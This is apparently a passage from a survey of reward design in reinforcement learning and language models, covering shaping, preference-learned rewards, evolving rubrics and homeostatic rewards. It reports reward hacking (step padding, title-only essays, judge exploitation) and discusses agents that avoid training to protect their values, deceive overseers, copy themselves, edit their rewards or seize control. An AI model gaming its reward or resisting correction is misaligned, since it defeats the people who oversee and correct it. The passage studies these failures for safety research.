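A designer who wants to speed up learning might also reward the agent at every step with the value of its current state. An agent that finishes then gets 1 for its current state and 1 for reaching the goal, a total of 2. An agent that waits forever gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so the best policy is now never to finish.

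Potential-based shaping can use the same values safely. Each step of waiting earns $0.9 \times 1 - 1 = -0.1$, for a discounted total of −1 if the agent waits forever. Finishing earns the goal's reward of 1 but gives up a potential of 1, for a total of 0, so the agent does better by finishing.

| | Primary reward only | Value added as reward | Value used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1 | 2 | 0 |
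| Wait for ever | 0 | 10 | −1 |

A bonus equal to only part of the value can cause the same problem. If the bonus is a fraction $\beta$ of the value, waiting returns $10\beta$ and finishing returns $1 + \beta$, so waiting is better once $\beta$ exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. With a discount of 0.99, the threshold drops to 1/99. The more weight an agent gives to future reward, the smaller the bonus that will stop it from finishing.

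### Rewards learned from people who think ahead

A reward function can contain this mistake even if no designer put it there. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short behaviour clips, ask which they prefer, and fit a function that predicts their answers. But people think ahead when they choose. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or want to stay healthy, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

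In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied how much harm this can do. Their example has three states. The common state gives no reward, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. Success takes the agent to the instrumental goal, which gives a reward of $-1$ per step. One more move takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. There are no episodes, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step.

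With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, a full round lasts 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and yields a total reward of $20 - 1 = 19$, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, receiving a reward of −1 per step.

The instrumental goal still has a high value because the large reward is only one move away. The table gives each state's value relative to the common state, along with a reward function that is 80 percent true reward and 20 percent value.

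| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 2.55 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.78 |

Under the mixed reward, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 2.55 per step, while one that keeps going round earns an average of $(2.55 + 19.78)/17$, or about 1.31. Staying at the instrumental goal is therefore the best policy under the mixed reward, although it is the worst under the true reward.

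Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen with any degree of mixing if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. Their proof requires $\epsilon$ to be below a third of the degree of mixing and $M$ to be above 9 divided by the square of that degree. For a 10 percent mix, that means $\epsilon$ below 1/30 and $M$ above 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$ any mix above about 13 percent produces the worst outcome. But a 10 percent mix does no harm in that environment. The theorem shows only that every degree of mixing is disastrous in some environments.

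The mixing itself comes from a model of human judgement. A person rates a clip by the rewards it contains plus the value of the state where it ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T).$$

The larger the difference between two ratings, the more reliably the person picks the higher one. The standard learning method assumes that people add up only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if people compare single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data is unlimited.

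In the example, people would prefer moving on from the instrumental goal to staying there about 89 percent of the time, and they would almost always prefer reaching it to remaining in the common state. Both preferences favour the right action. But the reward that fits them gives 16.76 for each step at the instrumental goal, while going round averages only $(16.76 + 18.88)/17$, or about 2.10 a step. An agent that maximises this reward stays where it is, although the people who trained it would have told it to move on. When the learned reward consists entirely of value, the worst outcome doesn't require an extreme environment. With $\epsilon = 1/15$, any $M$ above about 1.08 leads to it.

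### How well the assumptions fit

People usually compare clips much longer than one step. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the learned function becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in this case too, but their theorem about mixtures covers only exact weighted averages, which they consider unlikely in practice. In the version published at the AAAI conference, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) still leave a theorem about more general environments to future work. They expect the problem wherever an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit states with high value and below-average reward.

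The model of human judgement is plausible but may overstate how much value people add for the future. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) told annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Annotators who followed that instruction perfectly would not add any value for the future. Other research that Marklund and colleagues cite found that people often judge an action by how good it is compared with the best one available, which differs from both reward and value.

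The theorems also assume that the agent finds the best policy for its learned reward. Weak optimisation could hide the problem, which might then appear when a stronger learner uses the same reward.

### A ladder and a page of emoji

For a more complex environment, Marklund and colleagues rely mainly on an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It can collect the reward for finishing the level only once, but it can return to the top of the ladder repeatedly. The learned reward was high there, and the agent stayed. In *Private Eye*, another agent moved back and forth under a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect hiding behind it.

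Both agents did what the theory predicts, but human foresight may not be the cause. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program with access to the game's score replaced the human annotator. It compared clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, without identifying which step had earned the points. The learned reward may therefore have credited the steps just before the points were earned. In some runs, they also labelled clips of an expert's play as better than the agent's early clips, so the learned reward could have favoured anything the expert did along the way.

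Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, isolated the effect of rewarding a language model for intermediate steps. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers, and in some runs added a second model's score for the correctness of each reasoning step. The trained model was less accurate with the added scores than without them.

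The model had learned to write more steps. When it had to find the tenth term of a sequence, it began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then added a long series of steps, each a single word or symbol. The last few scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but there were so many steps that the total came to 146. Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding nonsense to correct solutions, which raised their total scores far above those of the originals.

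These scores measured correctness rather than value, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem about human judgement. It does show that an agent can learn to collect a reward for progress without making progress.

### Paying for progress safely

Gao and colleagues tested two corrections. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can never raise the total. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 receives 0 and one that scores 0.12 receives −0.78. The second, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward. When these differences are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, as potentials do in reward shaping. Both corrections stabilised training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

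Another option is to penalise the unwanted behaviour directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 0.3 when the model reasons in circles without reaching the right answer. The penalty works only if the grader detects this behaviour, and the agent may still find another way to collect partial credit.

A third option is to reward each action by its advantage, which is how much better or worse it is than the best available action. In the first example, when the agent is beside the goal, finishing has an advantage of 0 and waiting has an advantage of $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so the agent finishes. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that the exact advantage leaves the best policies unchanged, but agents did poorly in their tests when the learned reward only approximated it. If the estimate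 for waiting in the first example is too high by just 0.15, the agent receives 0.05 a step for waiting, or 0.5 in all, and never finishes.

When learning from human choices, a model of choice that better separates what people want from what they expect would also help. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly. In their hypothetical example, a program treats obsessive compulsive disorder and earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would bring no more reward, so the program might keep asking for one-minute efforts and never move on to longer ones.

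### Rewards that go out of date

A learned reward can be right when the agent learns it and wrong later. Suppose there is food worth 1 behind door A, nothing behind door B and a snack worth 0.3 behind door C, and an agent learns rewards of 1, 0 and 0.3 for opening them. If somebody then moves the food from A to B, the learned rewards for A and B are wrong.

If the reward function is frozen, the agent still gets 1 for opening door A and keeps opening it. If the reward function keeps learning, each visit might close half the gap between the learned reward and the food found. The reward for A then falls to 0.5 after one empty visit and 0.25 after two, and the agent switches to C.

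The agent still doesn't open door B, whose learned reward remains 0. Updating corrects a learned reward that has become too high, because the agent returns to where it can discover the mistake. If the reward has become too low, the agent stays away, so correcting it requires exploration or information from someone else.

A reward function with fixed weights can still adapt if it has a memory, as the recurrent rewards of Zheng and colleagues did, but adapting to a change unlike any in its training would require new weights.

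The same distinction applies to whole agents. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, whereas a person keeps learning what to aim for while acting. A person can therefore stop wanting something that no longer satisfies them, but the agent can adjust only as far as its memory allows.

In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues alternated between training the agent on the learned reward and collecting new comparisons of its latest behaviour, which they used to retrain the reward model. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, only 500 of which were collected before the main training began. If the agent found a way to earn learned reward without scoring points, later comparisons could expose it. When they froze finished reward models and used them to train new agents, some of these agents exploited the models' mistakes.

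The rules and scores of the games had not changed, so this experiment shows only one way for a reward to become outdated. A new agent reaches situations that earlier comparisons did not cover, and a frozen reward model must extrapolate to score them. The experiment does not show how quickly an updated model would recover if the designers' goals changed.

Updating also depends on good feedback. In *Private Eye*, an agent trained on preferences did much worse than one that only imitated the expert, unless the researchers also used the expert's play to label clips. The later comparisons came from the agent's own behaviour, so they could contain little information about good play that the agent had never tried.

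### What a reward reinforces

An agent that understands how it learns might deliberately avoid experiences that would change its values. This follows from an argument by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, about what reinforcement learning does to an agent.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. When an action is rewarded, a policy-gradient update strengthens the computations that led to it, which makes the agent more likely to act the same way in similar situations.

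Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the updates strengthen computations about those. If the robot later discovers that the button causes the updates, in Turner's view it would still have no particular reason to press it, because past training strengthened its tendency to clear up rubbish rather than a desire for reward.

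Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Training selects equally strongly, he says, for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal or, in the maze experiments on goal misgeneralisation, the goal's colour. He adds that evolution selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success as such.

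The argument shows that a desire for reward isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. Turner expected intelligent agents to develop some weaker desire for reward alongside their other values. In 2023 he added a note that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns a policy without a model that predicts its environment. By 2025 he had also conceded that language models, unlike the robot, have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the first updates could already strengthen thoughts about getting it.

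### Raspberries and blueberries

In the discussion of the essay, Turner described an agent that has learned to pick raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then encounters a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually find the highest-reward policy, but only if it keeps trying every action, and this agent might never enter the maze.

Even an agent with no foresight can have this problem. If the agent enters the maze with probability $p$, and its policy has a single logit as in the example with two levers, the average update towards the maze is

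$$p(1-p)(100 - 1).$$

This is about 25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $p = 10^{-6}$, where the agent would need a million attempts on average to find the blueberry once.

Turner's agent avoids the maze on purpose. It predicts that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, after which it would pick fewer raspberries. Suppose it has ten choices left, and a single blueberry would make it choose blueberries from then on:

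| Plan | Raspberries picked | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep picking raspberries | 10 | 10 |
| Enter the maze | 0 | 1,000 |

If the agent ranks these plans by raspberries, it stays out of the maze, because it foresees that a visit would change its values and expects to lose all ten raspberries. Without that foresight, it would expect to lose only one and might go in out of curiosity.

Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, defended the more cautious claim that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. He pointed out that no sensible designer wants an agent to explore everything, since it would eventually drop an anvil on its head. Designers will therefore presumably build agents that look ahead and explore only when they want to. Such an agent could also refuse an addictive drug because it foresees how the drug would change what it wants.

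Byrnes then considered an agent that, early in training, had received reward exactly when it completed the task. He thought it hard to predict whether the agent would come to want task completion, reward or both. If it mainly wanted to complete the task and later came to understand its own training, it would have a reason to avoid situations where one occurred without the other, because they could teach it to stop caring about the task. Its values could then remain stable even though they didn't match the reward.

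The deceptive system that Hubinger and colleagues described would do the opposite and take the blueberry to protect its desire for raspberries. Byrnes attributed the difference to how the agent learns. If training selects whole policies by their score at the end of an episode, much as evolution selects animals, a policy that scores well is more likely to survive. If the agent learns continuously, eating the blueberry may immediately strengthen its desire for blueberries.

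Another participant suggested that researchers could train an agent with both kinds of update and tell it which kind each episode would use. An agent that consistently earned more reward when the update evaluated whole policies might be reasoning about how to protect its values.

### Would a planning agent take the blueberry?

One critic argued that reward and the intended task almost never match exactly. When people rate an AI system's work, the system can nearly always do slightly better by working out what will please them. Ordinary training would then favour thinking about reward, and the agent could not prevent this by avoiding a few unusual situations. Byrnes replied that training won't necessarily favour the policy with slightly higher reward, because other features of training, such as a penalty on complexity, can favour one that earns slightly less.

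A second critic argued that the raspberry agent is inconsistent. If the agent can predict how the blueberry would change it, it can also predict the reward of 100, and a sensible planner would pursue that reward. The critic would bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would take the blueberry. Such a program improves by finding plans with higher predicted reward, so it could not learn if it avoided those plans.

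A defender of Turner's position answered that planning agents also rely on learned value functions, which might give the blueberry a low score even if the agent knew about the reward. The dispute is therefore about how the agent scores its plans. EfficientZero is good evidence about agents that rank plans by predicted reward, but weaker evidence about agents that use their predictions to pursue some other learned goal.

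The participants reported no experiment with the raspberry agent. Failure to explore is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, but the case for deliberate avoidance rests on argument and on an analogy with people. Long before people knew about reward circuits in the brain, they recognised that a vice becomes harder to resist each time they give in to it, and many avoided vices for that reason. The analogy makes deliberate avoidance plausible in an agent with similar foresight, but it does not show that current training methods produce such agents.

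One remedy is for designers to choose some of the agent's experiences. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents learned from a store of past experience that always included the expert's demonstrations, so they could learn about rewards they had not yet found. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents made no progress from preferences alone. Demonstrations of the maze could teach the raspberry agent about the blueberry whether or not it chose to learn about it. But the Atari agents weren't trying to protect their values, and this remedy might fail with an agent that could interfere with its own training.

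Designers would also have to decide whether they wanted to change the agent's values. An agent that avoids the blueberry is protecting a good value from a bad reward if the blueberry stands for reward tampering, but it is protecting a mistake if the designers want it to seek the blueberry rather than the raspberries. Byrnes welcomed the first possibility but worried that agents might fix their values in place before those values matched the designers' intentions.

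## Proposals to let agents learn their rewards from the world, 2025 and 2026

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose an agent whose reward function can be corrected for as long as the agent operates. This is one way to address the risk that an agent's values become fixed before they match what people want. Silver played a central role in the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton co-wrote a textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto.

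### Judging the recipe or tasting the cake

Silver and Sutton start by observing that, in much of a language model's training, a person judges what the model proposes without seeing the consequences. They call this prejudgement. A model trained this way cannot discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate.

A grounded reward measures what actually happened. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward, while an expert who only rates the recipe is prejudging the cake. Other grounded signals include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profits and the strength of a new material.

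An agent that maximised only one of these signals would be hard to direct towards its user's goals. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network could produce the reward. It would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and return a single number. If a user wanted to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wanted to learn Spanish, it might return their exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network.

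Silver and Sutton give no equations, but in the notation used earlier their description amounts to

$$\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid \theta(\eta)\,], \qquad \theta(\eta) \approx \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\eta(x_t)\Big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the network's input at step $t$, $r_\eta$ is the reward it outputs, and $U$ is the user's feedback. The policy $\theta$ learns from $r_\eta$, and the outer loop adjusts $\eta$ to raise $U$.

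In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that one can view the human feedback as the agent's overall objective and the network as an intrinsic reward that serves it. In the fitness example, the user's satisfaction is therefore the primary reward and the network's score is the secondary reward. The step count comes from outside the agent, as a primary reward does, but it is only an input to the network, which determines its value to the agent.

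Zheng and colleagues' learned rewards had the same two levels, but a program calculated the primary reward during the task. A user may report satisfaction with a fitness plan only months later, after the network has changed many times. Silver and Sutton do not say how the outer loop would identify which change was responsible, or whether it would use a meta-gradient or some other method. They also do not specify how often people would give feedback, or what should happen when users disagree or are satisfied with something that harms others. They present the idea as a sketch of one possible approach and report no experiment with it.

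Silver and Sutton have since founded companies to build agents that learn from experience. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, 2026), and Sutton's is Oak Lab (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*).

### Changing the goal when people object

Silver and Sutton see safety benefits in these agents but accept that they would also bring new risks. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand.

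A fixed system can become badly suited to its task when the world changes, but a learning agent could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or notice that its behaviour was worrying or upsetting people and change it.

Silver and Sutton argue that the reward function could also change in response to signs of human concern, so people could correct a bad one step by step. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources, but they argue that its reward function could be changed long before that point. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and change them when someone games the system or neglects long-term well-being. They add that, as with human goals, nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

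They also expect the physical world to cause delays. Drug trials take time even if an AI system designs the drug, and delays like this may slow AI systems that improve themselves.

A simplified version of the fitness assistant shows how the correction could work. Suppose the reward is the number of steps per day, in thousands, plus $w$ times the hours of sleep. Sensible coaching leads to 8,000 steps and 7.5 hours of sleep, and long walks late at night lead to 14,000 steps and 5 hours. With $w = 1$, coaching earns 15.5 and the late walks earn 19, so the assistant recommends the walks. The tired user complains, and the outer loop raises $w$ to 3. Coaching now earns 30.5 and the walks earn 29, so the assistant switches to sensible coaching, as it would for any $w$ above 2.4.

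The correction works here because the user notices the problem, can say so freely, and has lost nothing worse than some sleep.

### A choice among bad rewards

Steven Byrnes published a detailed objection in April 2025. He agreed that the most powerful future agents would probably learn mainly from experience, but he thought the proposed rewards would make them dangerous.

His main concern was specification gaming, in which the reward function itself gives high reward to behaviour that its designers did not want. A fitness assistant could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or raise sleep duration by drugging the user. A powerful enough assistant could force the user to exercise. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could gather money and computing power in case they proved useful, or bribe the examiner.

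Adding two of these plans to the small example gives the following rewards:

| Plan | Recorded steps (thousands) | Recorded sleep (hours) | Reward with $w = 1$ | Reward with $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible coaching | 8 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 30.5 |
| Late walks | 14 | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 | 62.5 |
| Sedating the user | 3 | 11 | 14 | 36 |

Any reward that gives steps a positive weight now ranks the paint shaker above coaching, because the shaker records more steps and the same amount of sleep. A reward for sleep alone ranks sedation above coaching. Changing the weights in response to the user's complaints therefore doesn't solve the problem.

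Byrnes therefore thinks the second level does not help. He pictures it as a small learning system inside the reward function that uses "good" and "bad" buttons to set the weights on perhaps a hundred measurements. He argues that if every setting makes a powerful agent dangerous, it does not matter how well the system chooses among them. He acknowledges that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread it.

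The network that Silver and Sutton describe could be more flexible than a list of weights. It could notice, for example, that the user's heart rate was too low for someone taking 40,000 steps. Byrnes expects a capable agent to find a new loophole after each such fix. His examples make a strong case against simple combinations of measurements, but they do not show that every network would fail. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though he says nobody knows what it is and expects it to look nothing like the one in the proposal.

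User feedback could also fail. A user might report being satisfied because the agent has frightened or deceived them, and the outer loop would then strengthen the reward function that led to that behavior. An agent that is good at planning might also try to prevent complaints that would change its reward function, much as the raspberry agent avoided the blueberry.

Byrnes's other concern was goal misgeneralisation. The agent judges a plan by its learned value function before any reward arrives, so it may carry out a plan that the reward function would have scored badly. The reward that follows usually corrects the mistake, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function. A second level would not solve this, because user feedback also arrives after the agent has acted.

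Byrnes expects step-by-step correction to work well for a long time. Developers already run an agent, notice bad behaviour, change the reward or the environment, and try again. For example, when an agent in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* collected points by going round in circles, developers could instead reward it for passing checkpoints along the course. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an agent is capable enough to plan around the developers' corrections. The method's success with present systems is therefore consistent with both his view and Silver and Sutton's.

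Byrnes also warned against taking comfort from language models that seem kind. Those models first learn by imitating human text, so they inherit some human decency, whereas the agents in the proposal would learn nearly all their behaviour from reward. He expects these agents to be indifferent to people unless the reward function makes kindness rewarding for its own sake, as human social drives seem to, and nobody knows how to write such a function.

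Rewards that cover only the next hour would give the agent less reason to make elaborate plans against people. But they would remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want, and Byrnes thinks really powerful agents probably need it.

### Teaching an agent while it is weak

One critic replied that human feedback would fix the fitness and Spanish examples. The critic suggested that an agent forms its values early, when it is still too weak to force people to approve of it. Any attempt to do so would earn negative feedback, so the agent would learn not to try.

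Byrnes replied that a powerful learner keeps exploring and revising what it values, so it would abandon an early lesson that manipulation fails once manipulation started to work. He gave the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. It would have found early on that losing its queen is bad, yet it later discovered when to sacrifice the queen. He also pointed out that nobody a hundred thousand years ago could have predicted ice cream, video games or fentanyl, yet people found all of them, and each strongly triggers innate rewards.

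The chess comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero could safely try a sacrifice in millions of games, and none of its values gave it a reason not to. An agent that had learned to value honesty might decline to try deception, just as people decline to try addictive drugs. Byrnes accepts such avoidance as an exception to his rule that experience corrects learned values. Early teaching could therefore have a lasting effect, but only if the agent had learned the right value by the time it could protect that value. If it had learned only that people catch liars, it would have no reason to stay honest once people could no longer catch it.

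The critic thought this kind of learning mistake was the greater danger. Many different goals fit the same history of reward, and feedback on everyday behaviour gives no guidance on choices far outside it, such as which kinds of minds deserve moral concern. Byrnes replied that he had focused on a more basic failure, in which an agent deceives people and seizes control, because the proposal did not rule out even that. Both agreed that people could not rely on any reward function to evaluate an agent far more intelligent than themselves.

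Another participant suggested that companies might have to solve specification gaming anyway, because agents that cheat are not much use. Language models released in early 2025 had been caught cheating and lying. Byrnes expected the companies to fix that behaviour with ordinary debugging, but he did not think the fix would carry over to much stronger agents. A third participant agreed that patches tend to work in every case people have tested, then fail in a more extreme one.

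Someone else asked what would happen if the world changed faster than people could edit the reward function. Byrnes said one option was to give agents human-like social and moral drives and then accept whatever they came to value, as each generation does with the next. The questioner objected that this has been tolerable only because later generations could repair earlier mistakes, whereas advanced AI might make some mistakes permanent. Byrnes agreed that the danger was real and defended the idea only as possibly the least bad option.

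### A judge that gets new instructions

Nobody in this discussion had tested a two-level system, but Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) introduced one for language models in the same month, in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*. They call it Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). A small language model learns to write essays using PPO. Its reward is a score from a larger model, the judge, which grades the essays against a written list of criteria called a rubric. A third model revises the rubric during training.

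At regular intervals, the third model receives the task, the current rubric, and a sample of recent essays with the judge's scores. For each essay separately, it checks whether the score seems right and whether the essay exploits a loophole, then proposes new or more detailed criteria. It then merges the proposals into one rubric. This changes the judge's instructions but not its weights. There is no meta-gradient, so the revisions depend on what the third model can work out from reading the essays.

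The small model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 32 or 72 billion. The third model revised the rubric 40 times in one pass through about 26,000 writing tasks. Another language model, GPT-4o, then compared essays in pairs, and Kim and colleagues converted the results into chess-style Elo ratings. The ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Rubric used in training | 32-billion judge | 72-billion judge |
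|---|---|---|
| Revised during training (MPO) | 1,168 | 1,244 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 1,084 | 706 |
| Fixed, the simple one MPO started from | 984 | 1,111 |
| Fixed, refined beforehand with GPT-4o | 970 | 1,050 |
| No training | 794 | 889 |

With the larger judge, MPO's lead over the next best method was 133 points, which corresponds to winning about 68 percent of comparisons.

The rating of 706 comes from the clearest case of exploitation. With the expert rubric and the larger judge, the small model learned to submit essays that were often only a title, and the judge often gave them 4 or 5 points out of 5. The trained model ended up worse than the untrained one. Two repetitions also failed, but they used the same random seed, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen. Training with the smaller judge and the same rubric did not produce this failure, so a larger judge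 is not always harder to exploit.

Models trained with MPO also exploited the judge, at times by writing only titles, giving very short answers or switching to Chinese. The third model identified these cases and changed the rubric, and training recovered. MPO therefore kept exploitation from dominating training, but did not prevent it. The evidence consists of descriptions of incidents and the quality of the final essays, without a count of how often each method's models cheated.

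Kim and colleagues also compared MPO with a rubric that people had improved by hand over more than 60 training runs, each time fixing the exploits they found. After a single run, MPO did better by 145 points with the smaller judge and 61 with the larger. This may be partly because its rubrics became stricter. Later rubrics gave the same essays lower scores than earlier ones, which left more room for improvement.

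The advantage was less consistent on other tasks. On moral dilemmas, the MPO model agreed with the verdicts of an online community 68.6 percent of the time, against 63.8 percent for the best fixed rubric. In mathematics it scored 50.4 percent against 49.3, a difference too small to mean much on about 5,000 problems. In summarising, its output was closest to human-written summaries, but GPT-4o preferred the model trained with the rubric it had helped to write. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own criteria. If so, the essay ratings should be treated with caution too.

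In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the outer loop relies on people who report on real consequences. In MPO's essay task, it relies on another language model, which no human feedback corrects. MPO also tests correction under easy conditions. The judge and the reviser were each more than twenty times the size of the model they supervised, and a title without an essay is easy to spot. Byrnes expects correction to work at this stage.

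### Criteria that change with the learner

By 2026, several groups were revising reward criteria during training. One reason, given in *EvoRubrics* (2026), is that a fixed rubric can be so strict early in training that every answer gets a low score. Later, most answers meet all the criteria, so the scores no longer separate good answers from better ones, and a model may start to look for shortcuts. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes similar problems with fixed reward models, including near-identical scores for answers of different quality.

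A judge that tested well beforehand can still fail in this way. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that researchers must check a reward on the answers the model produces as it trains, because accuracy on a fixed set does not show that the reward will stay informative. If a model writes eight answers to a question and a criterion gives all eight full marks, the model can learn nothing more from that criterion, however accurate the criterion is.

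The new systems differ in what they allow to change. In *EvoLM* (2026), one model writes criteria for each question and another answers it, and training alternates between them. The first model receives reward when a judge using its criteria ranks pairs of answers correctly. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a model proposes criteria to supplement a permanent set. It receives more reward for criteria that pass a check and distinguish between answers, and the system can drop a criterion once nearly every answer meets it. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains a reward model that scores the evidence a language model extracts from long texts. The retraining uses only examples in which the evidence score agrees with the outcome.

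*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about exploitation. In both tasks, training on a fixed reward model kept raising that model's scores while performance on outside benchmarks fell. The paper's method, Dynalize, searches for exploits during training and adds penalties for them. It performed better than training on the reward model alone.

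| System | What changes during training | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | The text of the rubric | The judge and the model that revises the rubric |
| *EvoLM* | The model that writes criteria | A judge with fixed parameters |
| *EvoRubric* | The additional criteria | Permanent criteria, a fixed checker and a fixed grader |
| Evidence-augmented optimisation | The reward model for evidence | Agreement with outcomes |
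| Dynalize | The penalties | The original reward model, and a judge that applies the penalties |

Each system relies on something in the last column to keep its criteria from going wrong, so its protection is only as good as that part. For example, a grader biased toward confident answers could keep rewarding confidence even as the criteria change. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that when criteria and model change together, they can reinforce each other's errors, the criteria can drift, and the results can come to depend on the evaluator. Outcomes are the anchor closest to Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards, but they are available only where something other than a judge's opinion can determine whether the model succeeded.

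## A searched reward meets a new task and a new shortcut, 2026

MPO and its successors revise their criteria when a model starts to exploit them. A reward function frozen after a search cannot change in this way, so its behaviour in a new situation depends on what the search happened to select. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer tested one such function on a task and an exploit that the search had not included. The paper is a single-author preprint and uses only small grid worlds, but Metoyer put the plan for the search and the final tests in a public repository on 28 October 2026, before the search began.

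### Rewards for relieving needs

The searched function is a homeostatic reward, which an agent receives for moving closer to the setpoints of its needs, as it does by eating and drinking in Juechems and Summerfield's account. Researchers call the remaining distance to the setpoints the drive.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proved that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the setpoints. The proof depends on discounting. Without it, the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that nearly starves and then eats does as well as one that stays fed. Discounting makes early relief worth more, so the best policy takes the shortest path to the setpoints.

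They also explain why hungry animals like saccharin, which doesn't feed them. They propose that because digestion is slow, the brain estimates the fall in drive from taste and smell, and saccharin makes it overestimate. In an older experiment that fits this idea, thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, although both satisfied their thirst. A reward based on an estimate can therefore go wrong when something changes the estimate but not the need.

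### Twelve numbers and a ceiling

Metoyer's agents act in MiniGrid, a set of puzzles with rooms, keys and doors. Each agent has four artificial needs, and a different event relieves each one: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and changing a door or opening a box. Every need lies between 0 and 1 and starts each episode at 0.5. At each step, need $k$ changes to

$$h_{k,t+1} = \text{clip}(h_{k,t} + g_k - s_k e_{k,t},\, 0,\, 1).$$

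Here $g_k$ is the need's refill rate and $s_k$ is its relief. The indicator $e_{k,t}$ is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, and the clip keeps the need between 0 and 1. Each need also has a weight $w_k$, which makes twelve numbers to search. The total drive $V$ adds up the squared needs, each multiplied by its weight, and the agent's reward is the fall in that drive:

$$r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h) = w_1 h_1^2 + w_2 h_2^2 + w_3 h_3^2 + w_4 h_4^2.$$

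A weight can be negative, in which case relieving the need reduces the agent's reward. The agent trains on this reward plus the primary reward for solving the puzzle, which is just under 1 for a fast solution and falls towards 0.1 at the time limit.

These are the numbers that the main search selected:

| Event | Weight | Relief | Refill per step | Reward at a need of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.0039 | 0.14 |
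| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Door or box | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.10 |

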